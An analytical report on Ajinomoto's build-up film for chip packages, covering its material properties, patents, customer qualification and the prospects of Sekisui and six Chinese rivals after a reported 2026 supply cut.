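Manufacturers publish four main figures for each grade of film. The coefficient of thermal expansion is how much the film grows when heated, in parts per million per degree. The glass transition temperature is the point above which the hard resin softens and starts to expand much faster. The dielectric constant, or Dk, indicates how much the film slows electrical signals. The loss factor, or Df, indicates how much of the signals' energy the film turns into heat. The table gives values for four grades from Ajinomoto Fine-Techno USA's brochure *Ajinomoto Build-up Film (ABF)* (2021), which presents GL as the new grade.

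| | GX92 | GX-T31 | GZ41 | GL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal expansion, 30–150°C (ppm per degree) | 39 | 23 | 20 | 20 |
| Glass transition temperature | 168°C | 172°C | 198°C | 171°C |
| Dk at 5.8 GHz | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Df at 5.8 GHz | 0.018 | 0.014 | 0.0074 | 0.0044 |

Expansion matters because copper grows by only about 17 parts per million per degree. A loose sheet of GX92 as wide as an 80-millimetre package would grow by 0.37 millimetres when warmed from 30 to 150°C. A copper sheet would grow by 0.16 millimetres, and GL would nearly match it at 0.19. In a substrate, the film and the copper hold each other in place, so the difference becomes stress that can bend or crack the board. Soldering heats the package to around 250°C, above the glass transition of all four grades, which briefly worsens the mismatch.

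The loss factor matters more as signals get faster. For a wire surrounded by insulator, a standard approximation gives the loss in decibels per centimetre as 0.91 × f × √Dk × Df, where f is the frequency in gigahertz. At 28 gigahertz, typical of fast links between servers, the loss is 0.82 decibels per centimetre for GX92 and 0.20 for GL, if Dk and Df stay at their published values. Over five centimetres of wire, the insulator would absorb about 61% of the signal's power with GX92 but only 21% with GL. A film that works well in a cheap computer chip may therefore lose too much signal to be usable in an AI processor.

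The copper also loses some of the signal. At 28 gigahertz, most of the current flows in the outer 0.4 micrometres of a wire, so a rough surface lengthens its path. Ajinomoto Fine-Techno USA says a smoother surface and low Df are the key to reducing losses. But a smoother surface gives the copper less to grip, so the film has to compensate with chemical adhesion.

### A recipe of compromises

ABF has three main ingredients: epoxy resin, a hardener that links the resin's molecules, and tiny spheres of silica. Silica hardly expands when heated, so adding more of it brings the film's expansion closer to copper's. Gotro compared the published data for three older grades. From GX13, introduced in 2005, to GX-T31, expansion fell while stiffness and dielectric constant rose, which he took as evidence of slightly more silica filler. The film also stretched less before breaking.

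Adding more silica makes other properties of the film worse. Nakamura and colleagues found that a film heavily filled with silica flowed less well around components, and that current leaked more easily along the surfaces where silica grains touched. Copper also bonds less well to such a film, because copper bonds better to resin than to silica and the film has less resin at its surface.

The Ajinomoto team found that grain size, too, involved a trade-off between flow and insulation. One reason is that halving the diameter of the grains doubles the total surface area of a given volume of them, so the resin has more surface to coat and the molten mixture thickens. The patent's solution is to control several properties at once. Silica makes up at least 55% of the film's solid weight, and preferably no more than 85%. The grains average between 0.05 and 0.35 micrometres across, their total surface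 area stays below a limit, and the hardened film lets only a little moisture through. Letting too much through would weaken the insulation, but if the film let through almost none, solvent could not escape during baking.

The choice of hardener also involves trade-offs. The GX grades use phenolic hardeners, while GZ41 uses cyanate ester, which forms ring-shaped structures with little electrical polarity. Polar groups in a resin move with a signal's electric field and turn some of the signal's energy into heat, so GZ41 has a much lower Df than the GX grades. But polar groups can also help a resin stick to copper. GL has an even lower Df and the same expansion as GZ41, but its glass transition temperature is 27 degrees lower.

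A rival can buy many of these ingredients. The 2017 patent names commercial silica from Denka and Nippon Steel's materials business, and epoxy resins from DIC and Mitsubishi Chemical. But it does not disclose the exact recipe of any grade on sale. For example, it allows 5% to 50% epoxy resin and lists dozens of hardeners and additives. A competitor still has to make and test a great many mixtures, although the patent narrows the search.

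The coating process is hard to do well. The manufacturer dissolves the resin in solvent to make a varnish, spreads it on the carrier through a narrow slot called a die, and dries it. In the patent's example, the varnish is 30% to 60% solvent and dries for 3 to 10 minutes at 50 to 150°C, leaving at most 10% solvent in the film. Too much heat during drying would start to harden the resin, which then might not flow when the substrate maker laminates the film.

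### The broker's tolerances

Zhongtai's analysts, as summarised by 中金在线, say that manufacturers must sort filler grains to within 0.5 micrometres and that the surface of the coating die must have an average roughness of no more than 0.1 micrometres. They say Chinese equipment does not yet meet the roughness requirement.

The analysts' filler tolerance of half a micrometre either way makes little sense for the film in the Ajinomoto patent, whose filler grains average at most 0.35 micrometres. The analysts may have meant coarser grains used in other grades, or a limit on stray large grains. Such a limit would matter because the patent describes boards with 6 micrometres of insulation or less between two copper layers, and a 5-micrometre grain could span most or all of that gap.

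The die figure is more plausible, since a scratch in the slot could leave a streak along a whole roll. But the die is a less lasting obstacle than the recipe, because a Chinese film maker could try to buy a foreign one. Ajinomoto also leaves the steps after the varnish to outside companies, so they have some of the coating skill.

### Patents

Ajinomoto has more than a hundred core patents on the film, according to Zhongtai's analysts, covering work from the resin's building blocks to the forming of circuits. The patents overlap, so a rival that avoids one may infringe another. A rival could avoid the main claim of the 2017 patent by using, for example, silica grains that average 0.5 micrometres. But the inventors chose smaller grains partly because they insulate better in thin layers, so the rival would need another way to insulate those layers well.

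Some of the patents cover what customers do with the film. The main claim of the 佐藤 and 依田 patent covers a method of making a circuit board, including the two-stage baking. A substrate maker in Japan could infringe it by using a competitor's film in the same way, even if that film had a completely different recipe.

Patents normally last 20 years from filing. Protection based on the 1996 application for the original film should have ended around 2016, and recipes filed before GX13 came out in 2005 should also be free to use by now. That helps a company that wants to make film for simple chips, but it is less useful for AI packages, which need newer grades. The patent on fine silica, filed in the United States in November 2016, should run until late 2036, and the one on baking, filed in Japan in March 2023, should run until 2043. Ajinomoto is still adding to them. *Resin composition* (奥山,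 2026), which the Japanese patent office published on the same day as the baking patent, covers films with 60% to 95% filler and an epoxy resin that can bind metal atoms.

A patent also applies only in the country that grants it. A Japanese patent does not stop a factory in Suzhou from making or using a similar film unless Ajinomoto has an equivalent patent in China. The Japanese patent could still cause legal problems if the factory exported its substrates to Japan. Patents are therefore a smaller obstacle to supplying film for Chinese chips used in China than to competing worldwide.

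### Why customers hesitate to switch

Ajinomoto developed ABF with a processor manufacturer that approached it in 1996. The investor blogger nikhs, in *ABF*, identifies the manufacturer as Intel and says it needed a film for the Pentium III. Ajinomoto still works with chip companies, which gives it a head start on each new grade. Equipment makers also adapt to the film. MKS's drilling examples are for particular ABF grades. A substrate maker that changed film might have to find new settings for its laser, desmearing baths and ovens.

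The film is also too cheap for a discount to be worth much risk. Suppose it costs $30 in a processor that sells for $30,000, which is near the top of the range Palliser gives, and a rival offers its own film for 30% less. The chip company saves at most $9 per processor, and would lose that saving if the new film ruined one more processor in every 3,300. If the film cost $5, one more in every 20,000 would be enough.

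This exaggerates the danger somewhat, because substrate makers test their products before anyone mounts a chip on them, and a fault found then wastes only the substrate. The expensive faults appear after the chip is mounted, or years later in a data centre. The substrate maker and the chip company therefore qualify a new film before using it in volume, through long tests that use heat, damp and voltage to speed up ageing. The 2017 patent describes one such test, in which samples spend 100 hours at 130°C and 85% humidity with 3.3 volts across the insulation.

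A chip company that cannot get ABF has to choose between a new film and having no processor to sell, rather than between a new film and a proven one. In an invented example, if each processor costs $20,000 to make and sells for $30,000, and a poor film ruins 5 in every 100, the company still makes $850,000 on a batch of 100 that it could not otherwise have built. Failures in customers' machines would cost it more than this, but a 30% cut would still make mainland companies far more willing to test other films.

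### Sekisui Chemical's rival film

Sekisui Chemical, a large Japanese chemicals manufacturer, is the best evidence that another company can overcome these barriers. A company profile published by the semiconductor events organiser ISES lists low-loss build-up films for FC-BGA among Sekisui's main chip products. Zhongtai's analysts report that Sekisui's film is used on a large scale in high-end FC-BGA substrates and that the company continues to supply Toppan in Japan and Nan Ya PCB in Taiwan.

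Sekisui changed the recipe rather than simply copying ABF. *Cured Body and Multilayered Substrate*, a Sekisui patent by Hayashi, Nishimura and Baba (2020), describes a film that also contains polyimide, a tough, heat-resistant plastic. As the film hardens, the polyimide separates into islands no more than 5 micrometres long, surrounded by epoxy that holds most of the silica. The patent reports that with this structure, copper gripped the film more strongly even though the surface was smoother, a combination that is among the hardest to achieve. Its preferred values are an expansion of 25 parts per million or less and a Df of 0.004 or less at 1 gigahertz. These are close to GL's values, but GL's Df was measured at a higher frequency, where losses are often greater, and the patent gives preferred ranges rather than the specifications of a product.

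Sekisui could infringe Ajinomoto's patents even though it has its own, because a patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention but does not give the owner permission to sell it. Still, Sekisui's reported sales to Toppan and Nan Ya PCB suggest that it has either avoided infringing Ajinomoto's patents or reached an agreement with the company.

Sources disagree on how advanced the film in those sales is. nikhs puts Sekisui's share at a few percent, in lower-end uses, and argues that it has never credibly challenged Ajinomoto in advanced grades. Neither nikhs nor the published summary of Zhongtai's note gives sales figures for Sekisui's film. Both are also arguing a case, nikhs that Ajinomoto is an undervalued monopoly and Zhongtai that others can break that monopoly. Nan Ya PCB makes both simple and advanced substrates, so its name alone does not show how advanced the film is.

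The two accounts are more consistent on quantity than they seem. If Ajinomoto has 95% of the market, the other 5% was about 700,000 square metres in 2024, based on Zhongtai's estimate of world demand. That would be enough for nearly five million of the large packages Ibiden described for 2025, assuming one substrate in five fails. Sekisui could therefore supply a substantial volume with only a few percent of the market.

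Sekisui wants more of the AI business. In February 2026, its semiconductor materials sales manager announced several new build-up films in *VIEWPOINT 2026* (Inoue, 2026) and said that AI servers increasingly needed the low-loss materials the company specialises in. Its researchers also use an in-house AI tool to look for new materials. This could shorten the search for a recipe, but customers would still have to run their ageing tests.

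A rival film needs more than good laboratory results to enter the market. In 2025, Uchida and colleagues at the Japanese company Taiyo Ink reported a film with a Dk of 2.9 and a Df of 0.004 at 10 gigahertz, slightly better than GL's published values. It survived 500 temperature cycles between −55 and 125°C, and light can form 10-micrometre holes in it without a laser. But the researchers had not yet tested it in complete devices, and a substrate maker would need a different process to use it.

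Ajinomoto is therefore not the only company that can make such a film, but Sekisui could not quickly make up for a large cut. If mainland China uses a fifth of the world's film, losing 30% of its supply would leave it short by 6% of world demand. Ajinomoto's competitors together sell 5% of the world's film, so even if all of that were Sekisui's, it would have to more than double its output to fill the gap.

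## How far Chinese substitutes have come

If Sekisui cannot fill the gap quickly, mainland substrate makers will have to look for a domestic film. At least six Chinese companies are developing one. Two of them, Wazam (华正新材, also translated as Huazheng New Material) and Niufeisi, had begun small-batch supply (paid deliveries in limited quantity) by November 2026, according to the Zhongtai note summarised by 中金在线. Customers were still testing samples from two unlisted companies, Yipasi and Yinghua. The 中财网 item of 15 August also lists films from Shengyi Technology and Epoxy Base Electronic but does not report their progress.

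Optimists expect the reported cut to bring these films into use sooner because substrate makers will be more willing to test them. The strongest claim was in research that 中财网 relayed on 24 November, which said that Chinese substitution was no longer just an expectation and that volumes were already growing.

China's self-sufficiency rate, which is below 5%, and Li's view that such materials are hard to replace are both reasons for doubt. A small batch may also go into simple chips, which would be weak evidence that a film suits large AI packages. James was more cautious than the optimists, and his headline described the Chinese films as in a "race to qualify".

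### From a sample to a volume order

Qualification starts with a few rolls of sample film. The substrate maker presses the film onto test boards, drills it, plates it with copper and measures how well the copper sticks. Many faults, such as trapped air, uneven thickness or resin left at the bottom of the holes, appear within weeks. The film maker then adjusts the recipe, which may worsen another property, and sends new samples. This stage can take from a few months to well over a year, depending on the number of rounds.

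Finished substrates then go through reliability tests. Many companies follow standards from JEDEC, an American industry body. The tester exposes the parts to soldering heat several times, then divides them into groups. One group may cycle between −55 and 125°C up to 1,000 times, which takes three weeks at two cycles an hour. Another may spend 1,000 hours, or six weeks, at 150°C. A third spends four days in hot, damp air with a voltage across the insulation. With preparation and inspection, a round takes perhaps two or three months. Typical failures are cracked connections between layers, layers that separate, and copper that creeps through the insulation until it connects two wires.

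The chip company then mounts real chips on the substrates. A film that passed every earlier test can still fail at this stage because the package warps and lifts some of the chip's contacts, or because signals lose too much strength. Approval usually covers one product from one substrate maker, so a film approved for a network chip must repeat much of the testing for an AI processor. A reasonable estimate for this stage is six months to a year.

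Passing these tests leaves a large uncertainty about rare faults. A common JEDEC scheme takes 77 parts from each of three production lots and allows no failures. If all 231 survive, the tester can be 90% confident that fewer than 1% of such parts would fail. That limit is too high for a $30,000 processor, because one extra failure in 3,300 could cancel the saving from cheaper film. To show with the same confidence that the failure rate is below one in 3,300, the tester would need about 7,600 parts without a failure.

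Small-batch supply helps to provide that evidence. Packages of the type Ibiden described for 2025 would need only about 1,100 square metres of film for 7,600 good substrates, so a customer can learn a lot from even modest deliveries. The customer also learns whether later rolls behave like early ones, and a film maker may fail at this point because its production varies. Zhongtai's analysts warn that the film's electrical properties fluctuate if the proportion of filler is off by more than 10%.

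A film that runs into no serious problems could plausibly go from first sample to volume supply in one and a half to three years. Ajinomoto had a prototype in 1996 and its first adoption in 1999, though it spent much of that time looking for a buyer. Volume production can also slip by years, as it did for Fastprint's FC-BGA substrates.

A customer that urgently needs film can shorten the approval process by running stages in parallel and paying for substrates that fail, but it cannot shorten the 1,000-hour oven test. Once a film is in use, the same slow process protects its maker. Wazam observes in a share-sale prospectus that customers seldom change a supplier they have approved, which keeps newcomers out (华正新材, 2026). The company was describing its established business in copper-clad laminate, the board material used in printed circuits, but in build-up film it is a newcomer and faces the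 same barrier.

### Wazam's CBF

Wazam is the best documented of the six because it is listed in Shanghai and published that prospectus in August 2026. It calls its film CBF and says it is for computing chips such as CPUs and GPUs, the tiny motors that focus phone cameras, and power management chips. It also claims a significant technical advantage in CBF and several other products. But the prospectus gives no figures for the film's expansion, signal loss or adhesion to copper, so outsiders cannot compare CBF with any grade of ABF.

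The company's own description is cautious. 华正新材's *2025年年度报告摘要* (2026), a summary of its annual report, calls CBF a material that Wazam has focused on developing in recent years and that "can" be used in such chips. The summary gives output and sales for laminates, heat-conducting materials and composites, but not for CBF. That omission alone proves little, since the figures also leave out a battery film that Wazam already sells. CBF's absence from a list of products that were gradually reaching stable production and delivery is more telling, because the list includes Wazam's other chip packaging material, which uses BT resin.

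Brokers' accounts suggest quick progress during 2026. In July, 中财网 reported that testing of CBF was speeding up. In mid-September, 中财网's *华正新材CCL量价齐升 AI驱动高端化突破* (2026) reported that substrate makers were validating the film, and by late November Zhongtai's analysts described it as in small-batch supply. The film may have passed an important test that autumn, or the brokers may have used different words for the same stage, since a customer can pay for film that it is still testing. None of the accounts names a customer, and Zhongtai's analysts list slow customer validation among the risks to their forecast.

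Wazam's spending plans do not suggest that it expected large film orders soon. It wants to raise up to 1.2 billion yuan, with 1 billion for a plant making 12 million sheets of laminate a year and the rest for working capital. It has set none aside for CBF. But the board approved the plan in March, five months before the reported cut, and a first film line might be small enough to pay for in other ways.

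Wazam (华正新材) could afford to invest in film. Its *2026年第三季度报告* (2026) shows a net profit of 627 million yuan for July to September, up from 20 million a year earlier. That quarter's profit is about half the 25 billion yen Ajinomoto planned to spend on expansion by 2030. Wazam attributed its revenue growth to higher laminate prices and sales, and while that boom lasts, its managers have a safer and more immediate use for the money in laminates than in film.

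Many of those describing CBF's progress have an interest in the shares. In a report dated 3 April 2026, a brokerage began covering Wazam with a "buy" rating and mentioned CBF in the opening summary. Wazam itself benefits when enthusiasm raises its share price, because the minimum price of its new shares depends on the market price, and at a higher price it has to issue fewer of them. The filings deserve more trust than the brokers' reports, since a company can face penalties for misleading statements in a prospectus. But they all predate Zhongtai's November note, so they neither confirm nor contradict the claim about small batches.

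Even investors' interest in Wazam does not depend on the film. 中财网's *华正新材定增过审 CCL景气上行驱动业绩高增* (2026) reported on 3 December that the Shanghai exchange had approved the share sale, and relayed a broker's argument, based entirely on laminate, that the shares were cheap.

### Niufeisi and the other four

Niufeisi, also known as Newfilms, calls its film NBF. It is partly owned by Lotus Holdings, a Chinese seasoning company that, like Ajinomoto, makes monosodium glutamate. One of the August forum users called Niufeisi a Lotus subsidiary, but 中财网 described Lotus as a shareholder, using a term that usually means a stake without control. The same user claimed Niufeisi was already mass-producing mid-range film, but three months later Zhongtai's analysts credited it only with small batches.

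The same July item mentions a project to make 6.5 million square metres of NBF a year, equal to 46% of Zhongtai's estimate of world demand in 2024 and about 27% of 2026 demand at Zhongtai's growth rate. That would be a very large plant for a company that had not yet reached volume supply. 中财网 does not give an opening date or report that Niufeisi has installed any equipment, so the figure is best read as an ambition.

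Whether the market could absorb that much film depends on which forecast is right. The research behind the July item forecasts that the world market will grow by 10.9% a year in value, from $514 million in 2025 to $1.07 billion in 2032. Zhongtai expects growth of 31% a year in area until 2028. If both rates held over the same years, the average price of film would have to fall by about 15% a year. Ajinomoto has reportedly just raised its price by 30%, so at least one of the forecasts is probably far off.

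Shengyi Technology, which is developing a film called SIF, has much greater resources than Wazam. Wazam's prospectus puts Shengyi's 2025 revenue at 28.4 billion yuan, six and a half times Wazam's, and ranks Shengyi among the world's four largest laminate makers. According to the July item, Shengyi's packaging base materials have reached a leading international level. But these materials can include the stiff boards used for substrate cores, so this may not apply to SIF.

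Epoxy Base Electronic makes epoxy resin, one of ABF's main ingredients, and calls its film GBF. Making the resin could help it adjust the film's recipe, but the film also needs a suitable hardener, filler and coating process. Yipasi and Yinghua, both in Guangdong, are unlisted and do not have to report their progress publicly.

| Company | Film | Latest reported stage | Planned film capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
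| Wazam | CBF | Small batches, November 2026 | No figure in its prospectus |
| Niufeisi | NBF | Small batches, November 2026 | 6.5 million m² a year |
| Shengyi Technology | SIF | In development, stage unclear | Unknown |
| Epoxy Base Electronic | GBF | In development, stage unclear | Unknown |
| Yipasi | Unknown | Samples with customers, November 2026 | Unknown |
| Yinghua | Unknown | Samples with customers, November 2026 | Unknown |

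Zhongtai's analysts say that the Chinese companies have generally developed their own recipes and made progress on thermal expansion, adhesion to copper and the dielectric constant. Their list, which is not meant to be complete, omits the loss factor, which matters most for fast signals in AI processors. Elsewhere in the note, they say that only Ajinomoto and Sekisui can balance all the properties the film needs. That judgement carries some weight because the analysts are otherwise promoting the Chinese films.

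### What South Korea replaced after 2019

South Korea faced a similar problem in July 2019, when Japan began requiring individual export licences for three materials sold to Korean companies. The materials were hydrogen fluoride for etching and cleaning chips, photoresist for the most advanced chips, and fluorinated polyimide, a clear plastic for flexible screens. A licence could take up to 90 days. Japan did approve shipments, so Korean companies had to find alternatives while their supply was threatened but not completely cut off.

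Korean companies replaced Japanese hydrogen fluoride quickly. LG Display switched to a domestic supply within months. Soulbrain, which already made the liquid form, expanded its output of the high-purity grade by early 2020, and SK Materials began mass-producing the gas that June. Korean imports of hydrogen fluoride from Japan fell from about $67 million in 2018 to about $9 million in 2020 and were still very low in 2022.

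Photoresist took longer. Samsung bought some from a Japanese company's joint venture in Belgium, and the American company DuPont agreed to produce it in South Korea. The Korean company Dongjin Semichem passed Samsung's tests with a photoresist for the most advanced machines in late 2021, almost two and a half years after the controls began. Even then, South Korea still bought most of its photoresist from Japan. Samsung partly avoided the need for the third material, polyimide, by using very thin glass in its later folding phones.

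Build-up film is more like photoresist than hydrogen fluoride. Hydrogen fluoride is one simple compound, so a new supplier mainly has to make it pure enough. Photoresist and build-up film are mixtures that customers tune their factories around, and a rival with equally pure ingredients may still have the wrong formula. If Chinese film followed the timetable of Dongjin's photoresist, counting from August 2026, a first demanding customer would approve it around the beginning of 2029. The Chinese companies had a head start, with samples or small batches ready within months of the reported cut.

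South Korea also had an advantage that China may lack, because Samsung and SK Hynix bought huge quantities of chip materials and could open their production lines to local suppliers. The largest substrate makers in mainland China have Taiwanese parents, which may prefer to use one proven film in all their factories. A Chinese chip designer could press them to test a local film, but it would have to accept the risk of failures in its own processors.

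### How much of the shortfall local film could cover

The often-cited self-sufficiency figure is only an upper limit. James's article put the rate below 5% on 19 August, and Zhongtai's analysts gave the same limit in November, after small-batch supply had begun. The true rate could be 0.5% or 4.5%, and neither source explains how the figure was calculated.

Chinese companies can help fill a new gap only by producing more film, because customers are already using what they sell now. Suppose mainland substrate makers use 100 rolls a month, of which 90 come from Ajinomoto, 5 from Chinese companies and 5 from elsewhere. A 30% cut by Ajinomoto would remove 27 rolls. If the Chinese companies doubled their output, they would replace 5 rolls, or 19% of the loss. If they had been supplying only one roll, doubling their output would replace 4%.

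The size of the gap in square metres is easier to estimate. In 2025, Leading Interconnect spent about 11% of its FC-BGA sales on ABF. If the same ratio holds for the three largest mainland producers together, they bought between 440 million and 550 million yuan of film, or roughly 12% to 15% of the $514 million world market in the July item. If that share is applied to Zhongtai's demand forecast for 2026 and Ajinomoto supplies nine-tenths of the film, a 30% cut would remove between 0.8 million and 1 million square metres a year.

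If Niufeisi's planned plant were built and customers approved its film, it could fill the gap using about 15% of its capacity. Even a much smaller factory could make enough film, so the main obstacle for Chinese substitutes is getting customers' approval.

Simple products will probably use Chinese film first, because a worse film reduces their yield less. A film that lowered the chance of each layer being good from 98.8% to 97.8% would cut the yield of a substrate with 18 build-up layers by 13 percentage points. With four layers, the yield would fall only from 95% to 91%, which a maker short of film might accept. Simple substrates are also smaller, so they are cheaper to throw away, and they usually carry cheaper chips.

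Two of the three uses that Wazam names, camera motors and power management chips, fit this pattern. Sales for those uses would give Wazam income and production experience, but would ease the shortage only where customers would otherwise have bought ABF. Demand outside FC-BGA packages may also help Chinese suppliers enter the market. Zhongtai's analysts report small deliveries of build-up film already bonded to copper foil for 1.6-terabit optical modules, which convert electrical signals into light in data centres. They do not name the supplier.

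Local film for simple substrates could also free some ABF for AI products. If Leading Interconnect used Chinese film for all its simpler products and kept its remaining ABF for AI and high-performance computing, a 30% cut in its ABF supply would still reduce its output of AI and high-performance computing products by about 14%. That output would fall by the same amount if the company stopped making the simpler products, but Chinese film would let it keep making them.

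Chinese substitutes would be much more useful if Ajinomoto cut mostly the cheaper grades, as the rationing explanation implies, because Chinese companies have the best chance of replacing those. If Ajinomoto withheld film for AI chips instead, local companies could do little to help for several years.

On this evidence, Chinese film will probably cover less than a tenth of a 30% shortfall in the first year after August 2026, and a fifth would be a very good result. By 2028 or 2029 it could cover most of the shortfall in simple grades, provided at least one of the six films passes its tests and its maker builds a plant. Large AI packages will probably be the last to use it. These are rough estimates, and a published order from a major substrate maker would justify raising them.

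Ajinomoto could also slow the substitutes by supplying more film. Zhongtai's analysts list renewed foreign supply and price competition among the risks for Chinese producers. Ajinomoto's margin was above 50% before its latest price rise, so it could cut prices by a third from that earlier level and still make a profit. Customers still testing a Chinese film might then abandon it. Those already using one in volume would be harder to win back, as Japan's hydrogen fluoride exporters found in South Korea.
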